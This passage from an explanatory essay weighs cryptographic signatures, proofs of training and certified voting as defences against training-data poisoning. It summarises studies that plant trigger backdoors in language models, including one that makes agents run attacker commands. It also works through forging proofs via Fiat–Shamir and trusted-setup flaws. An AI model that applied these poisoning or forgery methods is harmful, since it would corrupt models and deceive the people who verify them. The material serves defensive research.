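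The loss can be much larger when a prover chains together the proofs for successive training steps. The standard security argument extracts the witness one step at a time, from the last proof back to the first, and each extractor has to run the one before it. If every extractor takes twice as long as the program it works on, going back 128 steps takes 2^128 times as long as running the original prover. The argument then gives no concrete guarantee for a run of a million steps, although there may be no actual attack. Combining the million proofs in a tree reduces the depth to 20 and the slowdown to a factor of about a million.

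The failure probability in a security game comes only from the random choices that generate the keys and from the attacker's own coin tosses. Whether the underlying problem is hard isn't random in this sense, and the theorem assumes that no fast algorithm for it exists. Suppose a cautious engineer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will publish a practical attack on her signature scheme in the coming year. That estimate is her own judgement, but it is about 10^35 times larger than 2^−128, and it belongs in the sum if the sum is supposed to describe the real world. The risk is also perfectly correlated across contributors, since a broken scheme exposes every key at once.

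### How many poisoned documents are enough?

The third term depends on k, so it matters how many corrupted records an attacker needs. Researchers used to express this number as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed a fixed share, large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share is the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

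The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. They compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

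The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The smallest model had seen about a twentieth as much clean text, which made hardly any difference. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

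Producing gibberish is about the simplest hidden behaviour possible, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

In a harder test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked in any of five runs. With 2,500, at most 1.4% of prompts led to at least one success in 32 tries. The highest rate by this measure, 92.7%, came from poisoning 0.1% of the corpus,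 or roughly 500,000 documents.

So the number of documents needed isn't always 250. The behaviour here was more complicated and had to survive more training, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. The runs with fewer documents were also noisy. With one type of trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on more clean text, but each figure comes from a single run.

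For fine-tuning, the follow-ups mostly agree that the count matters more than the share, and they find higher thresholds:

- *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden tool call. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.
- *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer in German when it saw a trigger. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough and 400 were not. With 500, adding clean data weakened the effect once a typical batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect survived 400,000 clean examples.

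Image classifiers can be far more vulnerable. In *Checkerboard* (2026), poisoning one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produced a backdoor that worked 74% of the time.

More clean data does dilute the harm from an attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the loss of quality grows roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

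Experiments like these can show that some number of records is enough for an attacker, but not that a smaller number is safe, because the next attack may be better. Even if we take 250 as the limit, signatures on a large corpus leave the third term uncomfortably high. Suppose 1,000 signers supply 100 million documents, 100,000 each. A single stolen key then gives an attacker 400 times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed, and the third term is back at 63%. Spreading the corpus over 400,000 signers with 250 documents each doesn't help, because at 0.1% a year about 400 of them lose their keys, and a poisoner who collects those keys again controls about 100,000 documents.

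### Certifying a prediction by a vote

A robustness certificate replaces guesses about k with a proof, usually by way of a majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Suppose the company splits its 1,000 contributors into 100 groups of ten, in the order in which they registered, and trains one filter per group. On a certain message, 71 filters vote "spam" and 29 vote "legitimate", and a tie counts as legitimate. Someone who controls one contributor can change one group's filter, and each changed vote shrinks the lead by two. After 20 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and the message is still spam. After 21 it is 50 to 50, and the message gets through. The certificate is therefore

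⌊(71 − (29 + 1))/2⌋ = 20 contributors.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives this form of the count, with the extra 1 for an unfavourable tie, and credits the voting scheme to Levine and Feizi (2021). The paper counts changed labels, but this example counts contributors, which works only if they sign their records. With signed records, the message is safe unless the poisoner obtains more than 20 keys. If contributors lose keys independently, the chance of that is below 10^−20.

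The company can even deal with the 20 firms that keep their keys on shared servers by filling each group with contributors from a single firm. One burglary then changes only five votes, so the certificate covers four burglaries. The chance of five burglaries in a year is about 10^−11. This works only if the company knows which contributors share a server and the firms don't all run the same flawed software.

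The drawback is that each filter learns from 100 messages instead of 10,000, so the filters make more mistakes and disagree more often. This narrows the lead and weakens the certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a way to use fewer, larger groups. The ordinary count assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a group's vote. They instead compute how many wrong labels each group's model can withstand before its vote changes, then find the smallest total that would change the outcome. If each vote in the example above took at least three wrong labels to change, the attacker would need at least 63 to change 21 votes, and the certificate would rise from 20 labels to 62.

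On CIFAR-10, this method with ten groups tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels for the median test image than the ordinary count with 1,000 groups. The exact version applies to idealised networks of infinite width and covers only attackers who change labels but not images.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, allow a more versatile attacker, who may alter training inputs, labels and the test input together. Their models train on random subsamples with added noise. The experiments used ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 models on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Because the method estimates the vote by sampling, a certificate can be wrong with probability up to 0.1%, which is acceptable in statistics but which a cryptographer would consider a broken scheme.

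Ordinary training can also be certified without voting. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight and widen that interval at each step by the most the poison could have contributed. At the end, they check whether any weights within the limits would give a wrong answer. Suppose a batch has 100 records, one of them poisoned, the learning rate is 0.1, and the algorithm clips each record's gradient to between −1 and 1. The poisoned record can then shift a weight by up to 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002. After 1,000 such steps, the weight could be off by 2 in either direction, which for many networks covers almost any value it might take. The real intervals grow faster, because uncertain weights make the clean records' gradients uncertain too. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the intervals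 become useless within a few training steps on some tasks.

These methods are far from practical for language models. To certify an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning side of a vote needs a lead of 500, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Few people would want answers from models that small, even with certification.

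### A stable prediction can be wrong

The certificates above guarantee that poisoning hasn't changed a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. A filter that labels every message spam, whatever its training data, would be certified against any amount of poisoning. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a stronger certificate, which guarantees that a prediction is correct if the true rule belongs to the assumed class and the attacker has corrupted at most a stated share η of the data.

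They trust a prediction only if every rule that fits the data reasonably well agrees on it. Suppose the company's sample includes 50 messages labelled "spam" that contain the word "casino" and no other candidate word. Any blocklist without "casino" gets all 50 wrong. The true blocklist agrees with every clean record, so if the attacker corrupted at most 49 records, it gets at most 49 wrong. It must therefore contain "casino", and the company can be certain that new messages with that word are spam. This certificate is better than the worst-case bounds suggest because the data happen to rule out every blocklist without "casino".

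This guarantee is of little use for flexible models. A large neural network can usually fit its training data perfectly in many ways that give different predictions for a new input. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners* (Blum and Saless, 2026) points out that the learner then has to abstain. The general method also retrains the model for every new input. The paper proposes a modified guarantee that is still meaningful for flexible model classes, and faster algorithms for some of them, but these are early theoretical results.

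### What the negligible terms are good for

The sum arguably understates the value of cryptography, because it counts only the risk that remains after cryptography has been applied. The third term is 63% for a pipeline that accepts records from 1,000 known people. Without signatures and a proof of training, that term would also have to include the risk from the contractor and from everyone who can write to the database or intercept a file. Cryptography stops all of these attackers, whatever their method, so the company can concentrate on the people who remain.

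Signature schemes are also secure against an attacker who watches the system and adapts. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that existing poisoning certificates assume the attacker chooses the poisoned data before training starts. That assumption is unrealistic for a model that its developer keeps retraining on user feedback. Their certificates against adaptive attackers so far cover only estimating averages and linear classifiers.

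Negligible probabilities also stay small when added up over a whole training run. A run of a million steps, with 1,000 matrix products per step and 12 rounds of the sumcheck protocol per product, would have 12 billion rounds. In zkLoRA's arithmetic, a cheating prover gets through any one round with probability at most 2^−253, so the sum over all rounds is below 2^−219.

A δ of 1% is too high when training is repeated that often. If the company retrains its filter every week, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 41% when the runs are independent. It could collect enough mail to push δ far lower, but the runs would not be independent, because consecutive weeks would share most of their messages and all of their contributors. If the sample is unrepresentative in a way the calculation doesn't account for, all 52 filters will have the same fault.

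## Which assumptions would have to hold in practice?

All 52 filters could share an unrepresentative sample. They would also share any bug in the program that checks the proofs, any weakness in the signature scheme, and any contributor who has registered under twenty names. The company's guarantee assumes there are no such faults, and some parts of that assumption are much safer than others.

### Signatures, lattices and quantum computers

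In theory, any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem), but decades of failed attempts to invert the candidates suggest that they do.

A real signature scheme is secure only if a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problem behind elliptic-curve signatures, which are very common. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. Google's current processor has 105, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, but the researchers warn against assuming that progress will be gradual. Once such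 a machine exists, its owner can sign in the name of any contributor who still uses an elliptic-curve key.

Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the US standards body NIST will discourage quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. Sensitive federal systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Earlier transitions of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

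A signature on training data only has to resist forgery until someone has checked it. If the company checks its signatures this year and publishes the Merkle root, an attacker with a quantum computer in 2035 can't alter the dataset undetected, because the root depends only on a hash function. Dahme puts the strength of SHA-256 against quantum attacks at 128 bits. Encryption, by contrast, has to last as long as the data must stay secret, because an eavesdropper can store ciphertexts now and decrypt them later.

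Many of the quantum-resistant replacements rely on lattice problems, as does FHE. According to CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption*, Anthropic said on November 30, 2026, that an algorithm it had developed had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum encryption standards. The US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems, while Britain's government and Germany's cyber agency saw no immediate threat. A weakness in one encryption standard would not necessarily affect signatures. But a much faster algorithm for lattice problems in general would weaken both FHE and ML-DSA, the signature scheme in Dahme's design, though not hash-based signatures.

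For long computations, FHE also has to assume that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under that same key. The server needs this ciphertext to refresh others by bootstrapping, but its safety doesn't follow from the hardness of lattice problems. Suppose someone alters a secure scheme so that it outputs the key in the clear whenever the message is the key. The altered scheme still passes the usual security game, because an attacker who doesn't know the key can't submit it as a message, but publishing the ciphertext needed for bootstrapping would reveal the key.

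Cryptographers assume that the fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) schemes they use stay secure when they encrypt their own secret keys, a property called circular security. They know of no attack on the standard schemes, but they haven't proved circular security from the usual lattice assumptions. A chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, avoids the need for this assumption, but a million training steps would need a very long chain. If circular security or the lattice assumptions fail, outsiders can read the records, and a poisoner can again use the attacks that depend on seeing the sample.

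### What SNARKs assume

Unforgeability is a falsifiable assumption, meaning that a referee can run the signature game against an attacker and see whether the attacker wins. Gentry and Wichs (2010) proved in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* that SNARKs can't rest on falsifiable assumptions alone, at least with the standard type of reduction and against a cheater who chooses the false statement after seeing the public parameters. This limits what cryptographers can prove about SNARKs but isn't an attack on them. Alagic, Dachman-Soled and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantum Black-Box Separations* that some recent constructions avoid the limit by accepting a weaker notion of security. But Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, extended it to proofs that the prover updates step by step, which is how the systems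 for full training runs work.

Designers therefore use one of two stronger assumptions. The first is a knowledge assumption. Suppose the public parameters contain g and h = g^a, where nobody knows a. Anyone can pick a number r and output the pair (g^r, h^r). The assumption is that anyone who produces such a pair must know r, meaning that an extractor could recover r from their program. A referee can check the pair but has no general way to check that no extractor exists. If the assumption is false, a contractor might produce a valid proof without having any dataset that matches it.

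The second assumption is the random-oracle model. In the sumcheck protocol, the checker sends a random number after each of the prover's messages. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this interaction by having the prover compute each "random" number as a hash of everything so far. The security proof treats the hash function as a truly random function, but a real hash function is a public program that other programs can contain.

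In 2025, the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this difference. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a program for which a well-known type of sumcheck-based proof system accepts a false proof. The program runs the hash function, so it can predict the checker's challenge and make a false claim look right at that point. They could also rewrite any program so that its outputs stayed the same but they could "prove" it had given any output they liked.

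Bruce Schneier considers these situations highly contrived and doesn't expect the result to lead to practical attacks (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier on Security). For a proof of training, the risk depends largely on who writes the program, Train. The contractor can't insert a trap if the company writes Train itself. If the contractor supplies it, testing it on sample data wouldn't reveal a trap, because all its outputs would be correct.

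Recursive proofs need more caution because the ordinary random-oracle argument doesn't cover them. Each one proves that a checker accepted the previous proof, and the checker has to compute the hash, so the hash function is part of the program by design. No publicly known attack exploits this against an honestly written training program.

The company could avoid Fiat–Shamir by sending the random challenges itself. Gentry and Wichs note that short proofs with four rounds of interaction need only standard assumptions. But such a proof convinces only whoever sent the challenges, and the contractor can't chain interactive proofs together in the usual way.

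Many hash-based SNARKs also relied on a conjecture about error-correcting codes. The prover encodes her data with a Reed–Solomon code, and the checker reads a few random positions to test whether the result is close to a valid codeword. Designers assumed this test stays reliable even when it tolerates nearly as many errors as the code's redundancy could allow, and this assumption let them make proofs shorter.

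*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved several versions of this assumption. *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) did so too, for codes whose redundancy grows without limit. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) writes for the Ethereum Foundation that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. At 1,000 operations per attempt, 2^80 attempts would take about 30 times as much computation as training Llama 3.1, and 2^100 would take over 30 million times as much.

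*Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) reports that moving to settings whose security is fully proven roughly doubles the proof's size and checking time but hardly affects the prover. Using settings whose security nobody has proved or disproved adds only 2–3%. A proof of training takes so long to produce that a few extra megabytes hardly matter, so the company should insist on the proven settings.

A theorem that combines several tools needs all of their assumptions at once. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defender who does extra computation after seeing an input can be strictly stronger than one who publishes a fixed model. The result concerns attacks on inputs, not training data. The proof assumes a special form of fully homomorphic encryption, zero-knowledge SNARKs, incrementally updatable proofs, and problems that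 can't be solved much faster with extra processors.

### Bugs, setups and stolen keys

Even if the mathematics holds, the software may not implement it correctly. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes how the security firm could prove false statements in six proof systems because each system's Fiat–Shamir hash omitted some value that affected the check.

A small sumcheck shows why this matters. Suppose the prover has committed to f(x) = 3 + 2x, so the true total f(0) + f(1) is 3 + 5 = 8. To save space she sends only the value at 0, and the checker works out the slope from the total she claims. She cheats as follows:

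1. She sends 7 instead of 3 as the value at 0.
2. The hash gives a challenge, say 4. It doesn't cover the claimed total, so she can still change that total.
3. She finds the line through (0, 7) and (4, f(4)) = (4, 11), which is 7 + x.
4. She claims that the total is 7 + 8 = 15.

The checker computes the slope as 15 − 2 × 7 = 1 and the value at 4 as 11. That value matches the commitment, so he accepts. If the hash had covered the claimed total, changing it to 15 would have changed the challenge.

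In a real system with several such values, the cheater solves a few equations to get the false statement she wants. OtterSec challenged readers to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem this way. Fixing the mistake took one or two lines of code. Four of the six teams fixed it within about a week, and the other two took about three and four months.

OtterSec attributes the mistake to academic papers that describe only the interactive version, modular software in which each layer's developers assume another layer handles the hashing, and pressure to leave out hashes for speed. Ordinary tests don't catch it because they run an honest prover. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov found a related mistake in another deployed verifier, which computed the final challenge incorrectly (*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*). These systems were built for general computation,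 but proofs of training use the same components.

Some SNARKs also need a trusted setup. In one called Groth16, the setup draws secret numbers α, β, γ and δ and publishes them in a disguised form that lets people test equations without learning the numbers. A proof consists of three disguised values A, B and C, and the checker accepts if

A·B = α·β + x·γ + C·δ,

where x encodes the public statement. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers can forge proofs, so many people usually run the setup together, and it is safe if at least one of them destroys his share.

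zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two financial services whose developers left out the last step. Until someone performs that step, the software uses the same placeholder for γ and δ. A forger can then set A = α, B = β and C = −x for any statement, and the last two terms cancel. In early 2026, an attacker emptied one service of a few thousand dollars this way, and friendly hackers removed more than $1 million from the other before a thief could. If the spam filter company takes part in the setup and destroys its own share, the contractor can't forge proofs this way. Hash-based systems don't need a secret setup at all.

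A proof also covers only the constraints that somebody wrote down. zkSecurity describes a 2019 bug in a widely used library, where a programmer typed "=" instead of "<==" and left an output unconstrained. The service that used the library could have lost all its funds. Forgetting the range check on remainders in a proof of training would be just as serious. zkSecurity also reports that automated testing of three other systems more recently found seven bugs, though not all of them would let someone prove a false statement.

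This makes 2^−128 a poor estimate of the chance that the company accepts a false proof, though it doesn't give a failure rate for proof systems. The company also might not find out that it had accepted one. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited an old counterfeiting bug in the cryptocurrency Zcash, whose proofs hide the transactions.

Thieves also steal signing keys, even from companies that spend heavily on security. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in 2021. In 2022, criminals signed malware with certificates stolen from Nvidia, which Windows could still accept even though they had expired. A company that collects signed data has to revoke keys promptly and make sure every checker receives the revocation notice.

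### Who is behind each key

Anyone can generate a thousand signing keys in seconds, so the number of keys is not a reliable count of the people behind them. Posing as many people is called a Sybil attack. John Douceur showed in 2002 that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions.

The vote among 100 filters in the previous section withstood 20 hostile contributors. If the company accepts anyone with an email address, a spammer can register under 21 names, spacing out the registrations so they fall into different groups. The certificate then no longer applies, even though the cryptography is intact. Identity checks or signed contracts make this harder, but the guarantee depends on how well they work.

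Real people can also work together to poison training data. Raff and colleagues recall that Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from its conversations, to produce racist tweets. Verifying every user's identity wouldn't have prevented that. A company collecting training data needs an upper bound on how many contributors could be hostile, and it has to derive that bound from what it knows about them.

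### Data from the right source

The learner's guarantee assumes that the clean records come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will see later. The contributors' mail may differ from the customers' mail even if everyone is honest. Let τ be the most that any event's probability differs between the two distributions. If the same labelling rule applies to both, a filter that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the contributors' mail will misclassify at most ε + τ of the customers' mail. With ε = 2% and τ = 10%, the limit rises to 12%.

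The corruption rate η is even harder to check because it can't be determined from the data alone. A sample with 300 "casino" messages labelled "spam" might come from a mailbox with a lot of casino spam or from a poisoner. The company can bound η only indirectly. For example, if each of 1,000 contributors submits ten records and at most three contributors are hostile, η is at most 0.3%. The statistical guarantee then depends on the company's judgement of how many contributors are hostile.

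If η is higher than the learner can tolerate, or the data come from the wrong source, the signatures and proofs remain valid but the guaranteed error rate no longer applies.

### Why nobody can prove that a record is harmless

A SNARK proves that a given program produced a given output. Using one to prove that each record is harmless would therefore require a program that recognises harmless records.

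A cryptographic check could verify that a label is correct only if it used the true labelling rule, and a company that had that rule wouldn't need to train a filter. The 100 genuine "prize" messages would still pass, because their labels were true.

It could train the filter with and without the record and compare the results. This definition is precise but gives the wrong answers. Suppose the spammer submits two slightly different copies of his advertisement, both labelled "legitimate". Both count as harmless, because if either is removed, the other still strikes out the same words. An honest message counts as harmful if it is the only legitimate one containing "invoice", because without it the filter would block invoices.

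Checking every pair of training records would catch a spammer who sends two copies of a record, but the spammer can send three. The number of groups to check grows quickly with group size, and 10,000 records form about 50 million pairs and 3 × 10^33 groups of ten. Even a complete check would show only how much the spam filter depends on small groups of records, not whether that dependence is bad.

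Harm also depends on what happens later. A message containing "zephrin" and labelled "legitimate" may be a real note from someone with an unusual surname. It helps a spammer only if he later puts the word in an advertisement. The record can be the same in both cases, so no program that sees only the data can tell them apart. A proof can therefore check only a substitute for harmlessness, such as a limit on each contributor's records. Whether the substitute prevents harm depends on the learner and the attacker.

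### Three training pipelines

In the table, we apply these assumptions to a language model trained on web text, a model fine-tuned on records from 20 contracted labellers, and a small diagnostic model that five hospitals train together. We assume that any signatures on the data are quantum-resistant.

| Assumption | Web text | Contracted labellers | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes resist forgery | Holds for hashes, but few authors sign their text | Holds, on current evidence | Holds, on current evidence |
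| Encryption keeps the data secret | Not needed for public text | Unknown: depends on the scheme, if the data are encrypted | Unknown: medical records must stay secret for decades |
| The proof of training is sound | Fails: nobody can yet produce one at this scale | Unknown: possible bugs, and current systems prove only small updates | Unknown: feasible for a small model, but bugs are possible |
| Keys stay with the right people | Fails: domains change hands | Unknown: depends on the firm | Unknown: few keys to guard, but each covers a lot of data |
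| One person can't pose as many | Fails: one person can own many websites | Unknown: the firm knows its staff, but its client may not | Holds: hospitals are easy to identify |
| Enough signers are honest | Fails: anyone can publish | Unknown: one corrupt manager may control all 20 | Unknown: depends on the hospitals and their staff |
| Clean data come from the intended distribution | Fails: nobody has defined it precisely | Unknown: a trusted sample can test it | Fails: patients differ between hospitals |
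| Corruption stays within the learner's limit | Fails: 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor | Unknown: assigning work at random helps | Unknown: one hostile hospital may control 20% of the data |

For web text, most of these failures happen when strangers write the text, before a developer can hash anything.

The labelling firm's client can do more to prevent poisoning by asking the firm to assign recordings at random. In Dahme's experiment, the attack needed false labels on 48 of the about 182 trucks in the training data. If the firm had divided the recordings randomly among 20 labellers, each would have handled about nine of those trucks, so the attack would have needed six dishonest labellers. If the firm had given all the trucks to one specialist, the attack would have needed only that specialist to be dishonest.

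Sending every item to three random labellers and taking the majority helps as well. Two dishonest labellers out of 20 can then outvote the honest one in 18 of the 1,140 possible trios, or on about 1.6% of items. The client pays for three times as many labels. But labellers who produce fine-tuning data for a language model often write whole answers, and a majority vote doesn't work on free text. A labeller who writes 500 answers can supply as many poisoned examples as it took to teach a model to reply in German when it saw a trigger.

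The hospitals know who is taking part, but there are only five. If each supplies 2,000 records and one is hostile, η is 20%, and the worst-case guarantee against targeted poisoning is vacuous for any class of rules with a VC dimension of about five or more. The hospitals could each train a model and have the five models vote on each diagnosis. A unanimous diagnosis then stays the same even if two hospitals are hostile, and a four-to-one diagnosis stays the same if one is, but a single hostile hospital can change a three-to-two diagnosis.

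However, each of those models would learn from only one hospital's patients. If only one of the five hospitals treats children, the other four models may outvote the only one trained on children's data. During joint training, a filter that rejects unusual updates could similarly mistake that hospital's honest updates for an attack.
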